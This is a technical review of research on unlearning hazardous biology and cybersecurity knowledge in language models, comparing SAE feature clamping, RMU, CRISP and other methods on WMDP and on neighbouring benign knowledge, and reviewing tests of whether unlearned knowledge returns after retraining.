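With gemma-2-2b-it, the researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once and compared the results with versions of the model modified with RMU. Both methods could lower the WMDP score to similar levels. Clamping did more damage on the unrelated MMLU questions, while RMU added more loss on web pages. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference on MMLU.

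The two measures probably disagree because they detect different kinds of harm. Clamping doesn't affect most web text, because the chosen features are seldom active there, whereas RMU changes the weights and so can affect any text. Farrell and colleagues had to discard some features that affected multiple-choice answering in general when they tested another way of choosing features, and a few like these among the 10 to 50 could explain the MMLU losses.

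RMU's low scores may also overstate how much knowledge it removed. After RMU, gemma-2b-it picked option A on 62% of questions, up from 25% before, and a model that always picks the same letter will score near chance regardless of what it knows.

Another experiment tested whether the direction of the push matters. The researchers kept each biology feature as the trigger, but when it fired they pushed the activations along the direction of another, randomly chosen feature. In gemma-2-2b-it this worked much worse, with less forgetting and more added loss. In gemma-2b-it the random directions worked as well as the biology features' own directions.

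In the older model, then, the biology features seem to have served to detect the topic, and a large push in almost any direction then spoiled the answer. RMU appears to work partly in this way too. The result for the newer model supports the clustering idea more, because there the feature's own direction was related to the knowledge. However, the two experiments also used different SAEs, layers and ways of choosing features, so the contrast may not come from the models themselves.

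All of this is suppression, because the weights do not change. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a great deal before the approach could compete with further training.

### Clamping only when the context calls for it

The first follow-up papers kept clamping but tried to apply it less often. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped a feature only when it was clearly active. They also chose features by comparing hazardous text with benign biology papers, which should help preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

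They tested two versions on Gemma 2 2B. The first clamps the biology features themselves, which lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 58.6% to 29.9%. The second clamps a single different feature, which an automatic labeller had linked to refusals, when the biology features activate. This lowered accuracy to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. Accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2% with the first version and 53.5% with the second, but did not fall with RMU (58.3%).

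To compare the methods, Khoriaty and colleagues multiplied the share of above-chance MMLU performance a model kept by the share of above-chance WMDP performance it lost. The refusal version scored 0.82, RMU 0.81 and the other version 0.80. The methods are practically tied on this measure, and anyone who cares more about side effects would choose RMU.

The best result on WMDP therefore came from pushing along a direction with no obvious connection to biology. Like the results with random directions in gemma-2b-it, this suggests that the intervention detects the topic and then disrupts the model, and it is weak evidence that anyone has located the hazardous knowledge.

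The labels of the triggering features include the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, the spread of disease in populations, respiratory illness and its treatment, and even mental health during the pandemic. These are mostly public health topics, so the set does not look specific to weapons, even though the features were chosen by comparison with benign biology papers.

Khoriaty and colleagues barely tested adjacent biology. Their main description of the MMLU questions lists only history, geography, human aging and computer science. A footnote adds college biology, but they give no separate score for it. They also warn that their comparison is probably biased in favor of clamping on subjects related to biology, because RMU's only examples of what to retain were Wikipedia articles.

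### A gate for the whole prompt

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got much stronger results with a method they call Dynamic SAE Guardrails. It decides whether to intervene by looking at the whole prompt. For a prompt $x$, it computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a chosen feature is active}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}.$$

The method clamps the chosen features throughout the prompt only when $\rho(x)$ is higher than for nearly all ordinary text, so a passing mention of a virus in a history question no longer triggers the clamp.

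They used gemma-2-2b-it and the same 24-order filter, which left 522 biology questions and 275 cybersecurity questions. The model starts at 100% on these because the filter keeps only questions it answers correctly. They tuned each method for its best result while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU questions.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU in the biology test | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU in the cybersecurity test |
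|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 | 52.7 | 99.2 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 26.7 | 99.7 |

With side effects held this low, the gate easily beats RMU and brings both hazard scores close to chance. This reverses the earlier conclusion that SAE methods can't compete. But the gate's effect on adjacent knowledge is still an open question, because Muhamed and colleagues left the MMLU subject nearest the target out of each test. The biology test used history, geography, computer science and human aging, and the cybersecurity test replaced computer science with biology.

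A harmless question about vaccines would probably trigger the gate, since it would activate much the same features as a WMDP question. The detailed biology results offer slight evidence of this. Both clamping methods kept every question in history, geography and computer science. The only questions they lost were two or three in human aging, the subject closest to medicine, which is too few to prove anything.

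Muhamed and colleagues also tested a version that needs no hazardous text. They searched the features' public labels for the words "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and used the 20 best matches. Even this version beat RMU and the original clamp. Because these features were chosen only for their topic, the result is a stronger hint that a model can score well on this test just by no longer answering biology questions.

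However, the method can distinguish between related texts when it has examples of both. On another benchmark, the researchers trained the model on BBC news articles, then made it forget some and keep others. Performance fell by 98.5% on questions about the forgotten articles, but by only 4.2% on questions about the kept ones. They got a similar result when the model had to forget the Harry Potter books and keep a fan encyclopedia about them. They did not test the equivalent in biology, which would be to forget hazardous virology while keeping medical virology.

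Muhamed and colleagues designed the method for models that a company hosts on its servers. It resists some further training by users, as long as the company keeps the gate in place.

Clamping biology features has also become a routine way to test SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new type of SAE, scores each SAE by how far clamping lowers WMDP biology accuracy while MMLU accuracy stays above 99%. An SAE could score very well by separating biology from everything else, even if it couldn't distinguish vaccines from weapons.

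### Features as a guide for changing the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) addressed both the untouched weights and the missing biology questions. It identified features that are far more active on expert virology papers than on general biology papers. It then trained the model further to keep those features inactive on the virology papers, while changing the model's activations on the general biology papers as little as possible. The trained model doesn't need the SAE, so there is no clamp for a user to leave out.

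They also gave the models high school and college biology questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | High school and college biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| with RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| with CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| with RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
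| with CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |

CRISP provides the best evidence so far that features can help preserve neighbouring knowledge. It lowered Gemma's score on ordinary biology by less than a point, while RMU lowered it by more than six. The advantage was smaller in cybersecurity. Gemma's accuracy on high school and college computer science fell by one point with CRISP and three with RMU. In Llama, RMU did slightly better than CRISP on those questions.

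The biology questions are not very close to the hazardous material, though. The training was meant to protect general biology knowledge, and Ashuach and colleagues chose the best of 200 configurations partly by its score on half of the same question set. The same was true for RMU, so the comparison is fair, but the test is easier than it looks. Ashuach and colleagues report no exam scores for benign virology, where damage is most likely.

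Given a prompt about viral replication, Llama produced garbled text after RMU and a sensible paragraph after CRISP. Another model graded Gemma's fluency from 0 to 2 on a mixture of general and virus-related prompts. Its score fell from 1.07 to 0.92 with CRISP and to 0.76 with RMU. Evidently the models can still write some ordinary text about viruses, and they may also retain some of the ordinary knowledge.

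The features that CRISP suppresses mostly concern viruses and how diseases spread, so it separates virology from the rest of biology. Among the suppressed features in Gemma, one had a label about flowers but also fired on viral replication, and another had a label about financial crises but also fired on poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the SAE had mixed up several concepts or that the automatic labels were poor. They also caution that some of the knowledge may remain in the weights, and they leave attempts to extract it for later work.

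### Training the SAE to find the target

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, think that ordinary SAEs are badly suited to narrow targets because of how they learn. Suppose that an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts. Let $E_j$ be the energy of concept $j$, meaning the average squared length of its contribution, and let $C_j$ be the share of that energy which the SAE captures. The reconstruction error is then

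$$L = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

Training favours large, common concepts because capturing them reduces the error more. Capturing a further 10% of a concept with an energy of 100 reduces the error by 10, compared with 0.1 for a concept with an energy of 1. In a small Qwen model, the main directions in ordinary text had about 329 times the energy of the main directions left in the forget text after what the two had in common was removed. If detailed weapons knowledge has similarly low energy, that is another reason, besides its rarity, to expect no clean feature for it.

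Their remedy, SCALPEL, is a contrastive SAE. They rewrote each target passage in many ways and trained the SAE to give the versions similar features and other text different ones. They measured selectivity, which is how active the best features are on the target compared with background text. It averaged 1.9 for an ordinary SAE and 24.5 for SCALPEL. Subtracting SCALPEL's features gave a much better balance between forgetting the target material and keeping other knowledge than subtracting ordinary SAE features, and was competitive with RMU.

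Zehavi and colleagues tested their models on invented authors, not biology. The models had to forget some of these authors and keep others from the same generated collection. The test is demanding because the two groups share their style and format, but it is easy in another respect, since facts about one invented author don't depend on facts about the next. In biology, knowledge of how a virus becomes more dangerous depends heavily on knowledge of how viruses work. SCALPEL also does not change the weights, and its developers say that it doesn't erase the knowledge from them.

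### Ablating a whole cluster

All of these researchers chose features by when they fire or by their labels. No published study appears to have ablated an entire topic cluster defined by the angles between features and measured what the model lost.

The nearest study is *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which grouped features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations rose and fell together over a prompt. The groups corresponded to particular countries, words, target languages, and facts such as capital cities. When the China group was ablated and the model was asked for China's capital, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97% to below 5%, and the model named capitals of other countries, with Madrid first. Unlike zeroing feature 9163, this removed an answer. Groups also worked better than single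 features. Replacing one country with another in the model's answers succeeded 96% of the time with groups and 83% with the single most influential feature of each group.

They then measured how the ablations affected other answers. Ablating groups for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and 93% on translation. Ablating translation groups did not affect accuracy on country facts but cut accuracy on other translations to 83%. The groups for changing verb forms, such as into the past tense, were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on all three kinds of task to between 63% and 73%. Clean removal seems possible for separate facts, such as capitals, and harder for skills that many answers share, and virology involves plenty of both.

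*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) groups features geometrically, by how closely they align with the main axis of variation in the activations, and measures the damage from ablating them. This alignment has nothing to do with topic. Several features can jointly reconstruct that axis while their other components cancel out. Ablating one upsets this balance and does a lot of harm, whatever the feature's label. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart when the researchers trained the SAE again. The problem was much milder in Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the most damaging features had one. Anyone who ablates a geometric cluster in another model would need to check that the damage comes from lost knowledge and not from upsetting this balance.

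## Twelve unlearning methods and their effect on neighbouring knowledge

Most tests of feature clamping left out the subjects closest to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou focused on those subjects. They ran 12 unlearning methods on four language models and measured the effects on forget, adjacent and general data separately. On WMDP, the methods that removed most of the hazardous knowledge nearly always damaged closely related benign knowledge. Exam scores fell much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

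A general exam would not have shown much of this damage. After RMU, Llama 3.1 8B's overall MMLU score fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the 100 MMLU questions about computer security, however, it scored 58%, compared with 82% for a version that another method had left almost unchanged. Computer security is one of 57 MMLU subjects, so a drop there hardly changes the average. Many unlearning methods also train on general text to preserve the model's behaviour on it, which protects most of the knowledge MMLU measures but does not specifically protect knowledge of security.

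### Measuring change inside the model

Exam scores show what a model can still answer. Ataee and Triantafillou also wanted to know how far each method had changed the model itself, and for which kinds of text. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on a text $x$, meaning how badly it predicts the text, and let $\theta_i$ be one weight. The sensitivity of that weight on a collection of texts $C$ is

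$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The derivative measures how much the loss changes when the weight moves slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike, and the sum averages the squares over the texts. A high average means predictions on this kind of text depend strongly on the weight's exact value.

The sensitivities of all the measured weights form one long vector, $F(C)$ for the original model and $F'(C)$ for the unlearned one. The study's main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, is the relative difference between them:

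$$\Delta(C) = 100\% \times \frac{\lVert F(C) - F'(C)\rVert}{\lVert F(C)\rVert}.$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, with sensitivities 3 and 4, so the sensitivity vector has length 5. If unlearning lowers the second sensitivity to 3.5, the difference has length 0.5 and the shift is 10%.

The adjacency gap is the shift on forget data minus the shift on adjacent data. A method that acts only on its target should have a large positive gap. A gap near zero means the method changed the model about as much on the neighbouring subject as on the target, and a negative gap means it changed the model more on the neighbouring subject.

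The percentages do not measure how much knowledge a model has lost. Gradient ascent shifted Llama's sensitivity on forget data by only 4.17%, yet afterwards the model could no longer predict that text at all. A shift also does not show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed, since either could change which weights matter.

Ataee and Triantafillou sort the outcomes into four classes. An outcome is a no-op if the shift is below 1.5% on every kind of text. It is globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the shifts on forget and adjacent data. The remaining outcomes are partially localized if the model changed more on forget data than on adjacent data, and collateral dominant if it did not. They based the three-quarters threshold on the results, which had a clear gap between 0.66 and 0.85.

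### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Of the 12 methods, GA and GD train the model to get worse at predicting the forget data. NPO, SimNPO and DPO treat the forget data as bad answers for the model to avoid. RMU, Adaptive-RMU and RSV disturb the model's activations, and the other four use a mixture of techniques. The table gives the results on WMDP, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The accuracy columns show the relative fall in exam scores. The adjacent subjects are college biology, virology and computer security.

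| Method | Class | Shift on forget data (%) | Shift on adjacent data (%) | Shift on general data (%) | Accuracy fall, forget (%) | Accuracy fall, adjacent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | no-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Obliviate | no-op | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| RSV | no-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| RMU | partially localized | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
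| Adaptive-RMU | collateral dominant | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | collateral dominant | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| LoKU+FILA | globally destructive | 14.21 | 14.41 | 12.20 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| GA | globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
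| GD | globally destructive | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | 55.1 | 59.0 |
| SPUL | globally destructive | 5.24 | 5.54 | 21.87 | 55.1 | 59.0 |

Only RMU changed the model more on forget data than on adjacent data. Its adjacency gap is 7.05 − 6.04, or about 1 percentage point, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the adjacent figure (±1.19 points). RMU lowered the average score on the hazardous questions from 57.0% to 29.4%, a relative fall of 48.4%. Guessing would give a fall of about 56%, so RMU removed most of what the test can detect. It also lowered the model's score on the adjacent questions by more than a quarter.

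DPO shifted adjacent data by 17.82%, forget data by only 7.60% and general data by 0.22%, and the model forgot very little. Comparing only forget data with general data could make DPO look precise.

The globally destructive methods brought the hazard scores down to chance by damaging the whole model. Its accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 66% to between 24% and 27%, which is also about chance. ATU, Obliviate and RSV avoided this damage only because they had almost no effect on the model.

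### Biology and cybersecurity

The adjacent accuracy figures come from samples of at most 40 questions per subject. For this one model, Ataee and Triantafillou also give results on the full question sets. The table shows these results in percent, with ATU in place of the original model because ATU changed so little.

| Method | WMDP biology | College biology | Virology | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security |
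|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU (practically unchanged) | 70 | 77 | 53 | 44 | 82 |
| RMU | 33 | 74 | 49 | 26 | 58 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 27 | 71 | 31 | 26 | 32 |
| NPO | 53 | 76 | 54 | 28 | 58 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 76 | 51 | 27 | 48 |
| DPO | 64 | 75 | 53 | 39 | 70 |

RMU looks better here than in the smaller samples. Its adjacent loss is about 19% when biology and security count equally, as they do in the 27.9% figure, and nearly all of that loss is in computer security. After RMU, the model answered only 4 fewer of 144 college biology questions and 7 fewer of 166 virology questions correctly, while its above-chance score on hazardous biology fell by about four fifths. At least on an exam, this is one of the better published results for separating hazardous biology from neighbouring biology by changing weights.

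Adaptive-RMU's hazardous biology score was 6 points lower than RMU's, and virology fell to 31%, not far above chance. College biology still scored 71%. The damage therefore seems to depend on how close a subject is to the target, and college biology is probably too far away to be a demanding test. The last few points of forgetting may also do the most damage to related subjects, although this comparison is between two different methods with a single run of each.

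In cybersecurity, every method that brought the hazard score close to chance also lowered the computer security score by at least 24 points. One likely reason is that the two exams overlap more in this field. Another is the mismatch *SHRED* found between WMDP's cybersecurity questions and its forget text. A method must disrupt knowledge beyond that text to bring the hazard score to chance.

By the sensitivity measure, RMU was more selective in cybersecurity than in biology, even though it did far more harm to exam scores in cybersecurity. Its positive adjacency gap comes entirely from cybersecurity, where the shifts were 8.12% on forget data and 6.06% on adjacent data, compared with 5.98% and 6.03% in biology. The adjacent texts may explain part of the conflict with the exam scores, since for cybersecurity they are general programming material, while the adjacent exam is about security itself.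 The biology gap is also too small to trust, and a separate check of RMU on the biology texts gave shifts of 5.66% and 4.81%, which would make the gap positive.

### Differences between models

A method's class can vary between models. RMU was partially localized on both Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Only five of the 12 methods stayed in the same class on all four models. ATU was always a no-op, SPUL always wrecked the model, and NPO, SimNPO and DPO were always collateral dominant.

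RMU's good result in biology did not carry over to Zephyr, the model on which Li, Pan and colleagues first tested the method. Zephyr's score on the sampled adjacent biology questions fell from 52.5% to 35%, which is consistent with the sharp drop in virology they originally reported.

Most of the methods failed to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models. Ten of the 12 left its hazardous biology score at or slightly above the original 81.5%. Adaptive-RMU lowered it by 7 points, and SPUL reduced it to chance along with its other scores. Better tuning might have changed the outcome, since Ataee and Triantafillou list a single group of settings for each method and loaded Qwen in a compressed 4-bit form. The results therefore don't establish that large models resist unlearning, but they do show that a method's results on one model may not carry over to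 another.

### When the exam and the text disagree

Methods with a larger adjacency gap do not do relatively less harm to adjacent accuracy, though they should if the gap measured something that matters for exam scores. Across the 12 methods, the correlation between the adjacency gap, which is measured inside the model, and the corresponding gap in accuracy is −0.13, which is practically zero with so few cases. Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO look selective on the exam but unselective inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the internal measure picks up changes with no consequences or the exam fails to detect real damage.

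The fluency check suggests that the multiple-choice exam misses some of the damage to neighbouring knowledge. It uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After DPO, perplexity on the adjacent texts rose by a factor of about $10^{28}$. The model gave almost no probability to the words of ordinary biology papers, yet it still answered 75% of the college biology questions correctly. Choosing one of four letters is evidently much easier for a model than predicting the text.

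RMU has a milder version of the same problem. It raised perplexity by a factor of about 2,500 on hazardous biology papers and about 1,200 on benign ones. The model's score on biology exam questions barely fell, yet it became nearly as bad at predicting benign papers as hazardous ones. On the adjacent programming texts, perplexity rose by a factor of only about 26.

Perplexity can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a developer believe that knowledge is gone when the model still has it. NPO raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget texts by a factor of about $10^{40}$, but Qwen still answered 83% of the hazardous biology questions. The sensitivity measure uses the same texts, so it may mislead in the same way.

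### Knowledge holes

Written answers are a more direct test of what a user would notice. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are sensible questions that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget data. They tested RMU and three methods based on gradient ascent or preferences, all of which had done well on standard benchmarks.

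To find holes near the target, Ko and colleagues had another language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget texts. If a harmful text contained instructions for mixing two substances, for instance, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. A filter then removed any question that the forget texts could help to answer. To find holes further away, they trained a question-writing model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it when the unlearned model answered a valid question poorly.

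A grading model gave the unlearned models' answers 1 out of 10 on 75.2% of the adjacent questions and 98.7% of the more distant ones. These answers were usually incomplete or gibberish. The search for distant questions kept only those that had already produced the worst possible answers, so the 98.7% figure shows that failures exist in unrelated subjects but is little evidence of how often a user would encounter them. The 75.2% figure is more worrying because the adjacent questions did not go through such a search. It isn't an estimate for virology alone, however, because the forget texts covered drugs and weapons as well as biology.

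Repairs were only partly successful. Ko and colleagues either trained the models on the holes they had found or added those holes to the retained data and ran the unlearning again. Both approaches opened new holes and involved a trade-off between improving answers and keeping harmful content out. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* reports similar early evidence in models that also handle images.

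The 2026 multimodal paper focuses on text prompts and does not establish whether unlearning pictures of weapons also makes a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

### Questions that mix dangerous and benign knowledge

Some questions do not fall clearly within either the knowledge to be removed or the knowledge to be kept. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a common medicine, and its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential biological weapon. It is unclear how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer.

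Hu and colleagues argue that older benchmarks avoid such cases by keeping forget and retained questions far apart. Their benchmark puts the two together. In one test, they joined a WMDP question to a harmless one from a college subject and checked how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question survived unlearning. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that the original and unlearned models' answers share in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer.

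For the five methods Hu and colleagues tested on WMDP, the score on harmless questions was between 0.19 and 0.33 when they were asked alone, and between 0.03 and 0.10 when they were joined to a hazardous one. One unlearned model could still give a recognisable version of Euler's theorem, a result in number theory, but gave none of it when the question was joined to one about cloning part of a norovirus. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the joined questions. That model would also have to fit two answers into one reply, so unlearning may not account for the whole drop.

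Another test avoids that problem. Hu and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term that is common in the forget texts. An algebra question, for example, might offer "Mpro", the name of a viral protein, as an answer. If anything, this should make the question easier, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than a percentage point. RMU seems to impair the model wherever the vocabulary of the dangerous subject appears, and doctors and biologists use that vocabulary every day.

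### Books separate more easily than biology

NPO was one of the less selective methods on WMDP, where it shifted adjacent data by 12.24% and forget data by 6.06%. On MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which a model must forget some books and keep other text about the same fictional world, NPO shifted adjacent data by 0.03% and forget data by 13.29% in the same model. SimNPO and DPO did equally well.

Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the difference to how the models acquired the knowledge. In MUSE-Books, researchers first train a finished model on the books and then make it forget some of them, so the knowledge to be removed is recent and fairly narrow. Models learn hazardous biology during their original training, mixed with everything else they learn about biology.

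Similarity of meaning does not explain the difference. The forget and adjacent texts of MUSE-Books score higher on a standard measure of text similarity (0.35) than those of WMDP (0.10), though such scores also depend on style and length. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the 10,000 most sensitive weights for each kind of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adjacent texts of MUSE-Books shared 75% of these weights with general English and only 54% with the forget texts. In WMDP, the forget texts consistently shared more of these weights with the adjacent texts than with general ones.

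Two subjects can therefore be close in meaning and still depend on fairly separate weights. This supports the general idea of removing one of two related subjects, but the weights for hazardous and benign biology do appear to overlap. The book result is also less reliable than it looks, because MUSE-Books has only four forget documents, and the sensitivity figures for them come from part of a single book.

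The other benchmarks were less informative. On TOFU, which uses invented authors, most methods barely changed the models. On MUSE-News, every run either changed almost nothing or changed the model about as much on general text as on the text to be unlearned, or more.

### Well-connected facts

If shared weights make neighbouring subjects hard to separate, facts with many connections should behave differently under unlearning from isolated ones. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on the Harry Potter books and on US senators. They built a network for each subject, linking people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. Each prompt $x$ then received a score

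$$S(x) = \sum_{n \in x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

where $n$ runs over the names in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often each occurs, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is its distance in the network from the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry once and a minor character two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$.

The score comes from the texts, not the model's weights, so it measures entanglement only indirectly. It may still be a reasonable stand-in, because the toy model of Prieto and colleagues learned similar representations for words that often appeared together.

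Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then tested two unlearning methods. The first retrains the model to give generic answers to prompts about the subject. Models still recalled well-connected facts more often afterwards, but the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. After it, models recalled well-connected facts less often in all eight combinations of model and subject, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25.

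Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent changes shared weights once for each fact that uses them, so the facts that share the most weights degrade the most. If so, benign facts that use the same weights should degrade too, but the study does not measure this.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers rewrote prompts to mention better-connected names without changing the question. This raised recall from 11% to 69% in models retrained on generic answers, but lowered it from 13% to 4% in models unlearned with gradient ascent. The extra names might have raised recall by acting as hints, but hints alone would not explain the fall. Before any unlearning, a simple classifier could also predict from the network which prompts would leak, with an AUC of up to 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

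The correlations are weak (even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation), and nobody has repeated the test on hazardous knowledge. Still, the result gives developers a difficult choice between retraining on generic answers, which may leave the best-connected dangerous facts easiest to recover, and gradient ascent, which may remove those facts by damaging weights that other knowledge depends on.

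### Does the lost knowledge come back?

Ataee and Triantafillou tested the unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for relearning by briefly training them further on a small sample of the forget data. The RMU version regained an average of 27 percentage points of accuracy across the two hazardous subjects, nearly all it had lost. Its biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, compared with 69.8% before unlearning, and its cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 44.1%, compared with 44.2%. The Adaptive-RMU version regained an average of 30 points.

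The adjacent knowledge returned along with the hazardous knowledge. On the sampled questions, the RMU model's biology score recovered from 60% to 77.5% and its computer security score from 50% to 75%, both the same as before unlearning. A model is unlikely to learn so much benign material from brief training on hazardous text. RMU had probably suppressed both kinds of knowledge together, and the further training restored both.

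GA, GD and LoKU+FILA regained at most 0.012 on the hazardous questions. These models had collapsed, and their general accuracy stayed below 30% after the test, so their low hazard scores aren't good evidence of durable removal. Collapse isn't always permanent, either. On Zephyr, the model ruined by gradient ascent regained 0.17 on the hazardous questions, and its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%.

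Methods that shifted a model's sensitivity more on forget data also tended to let it regain more knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 versions of Llama. This is partly to be expected, because a model that lost nothing has nothing to regain. But it does mean that a large internal change is not a sign that the knowledge is permanently gone.

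## Whether unlearned knowledge returns after further training

The RMU version of Llama 3.1 8B recovered after further training, which suggests that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. But the further training used forget data, so the model may have relearned some of the answers. To show that the knowledge stayed in the weights, researchers have to rule out that the further training taught it.

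Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether models still store the facts they were made to unlearn. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others. The facts were independent of one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. If facts left out of the retraining also come back, the model must still have had them stored. For facts from a model's original training, accuracy on those left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, with every unlearning method they tried.

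### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the correct answer. Removal is complete when

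$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Even after perfect unlearning, a model with a rough sense of history would place the organisation's founding in the 20th century.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers estimate it with the retraining test. High accuracy on the held-out facts means the weights still contain them. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the facts are gone. For instance, if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some of them might not bring back the rest.

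### Recovery in Llama 3

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first covered the years of major 20th-century events. The second came from MMLU, sorted into broad categories with little in common. The third came from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, from which Deeb and Roger dropped questions that overlapped or tested a skill, leaving 785 of 3,260. The fourth covered random birth years for invented people, which the model had to learn in extra training before it could unlearn them.

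They tested RMU, gradient difference (which makes the model worse at predicting the forget data while training it on other text) and training on wrong answers. The main comparison covers versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

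The recovery rate was above 88% for the historical years, MMLU and WMDP. This slightly overstates the recovery, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original margin above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have returned.

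When the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, the model still scored high on the historical years after retraining. Stronger unlearning can evidently do severe damage to a model's other knowledge without removing the targeted facts. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that Li, Pan and colleagues had released with RMU.

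The invented birthdays were the exception. Their recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They are cautious about the result, partly because it comes from a single dataset. The birthdays did come back with an earlier version of the list, which contained a few duplicate names.

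The birthday result is consistent with the clean separation of recently learned books in MUSE-Books. Many unlearning studies use invented authors or recently taught books because such material is easy to control. Such studies probably make unlearning look more durable than it would be for virology, which a model learns throughout its original training.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge even when the hidden facts concern particular people rather than a whole subject.

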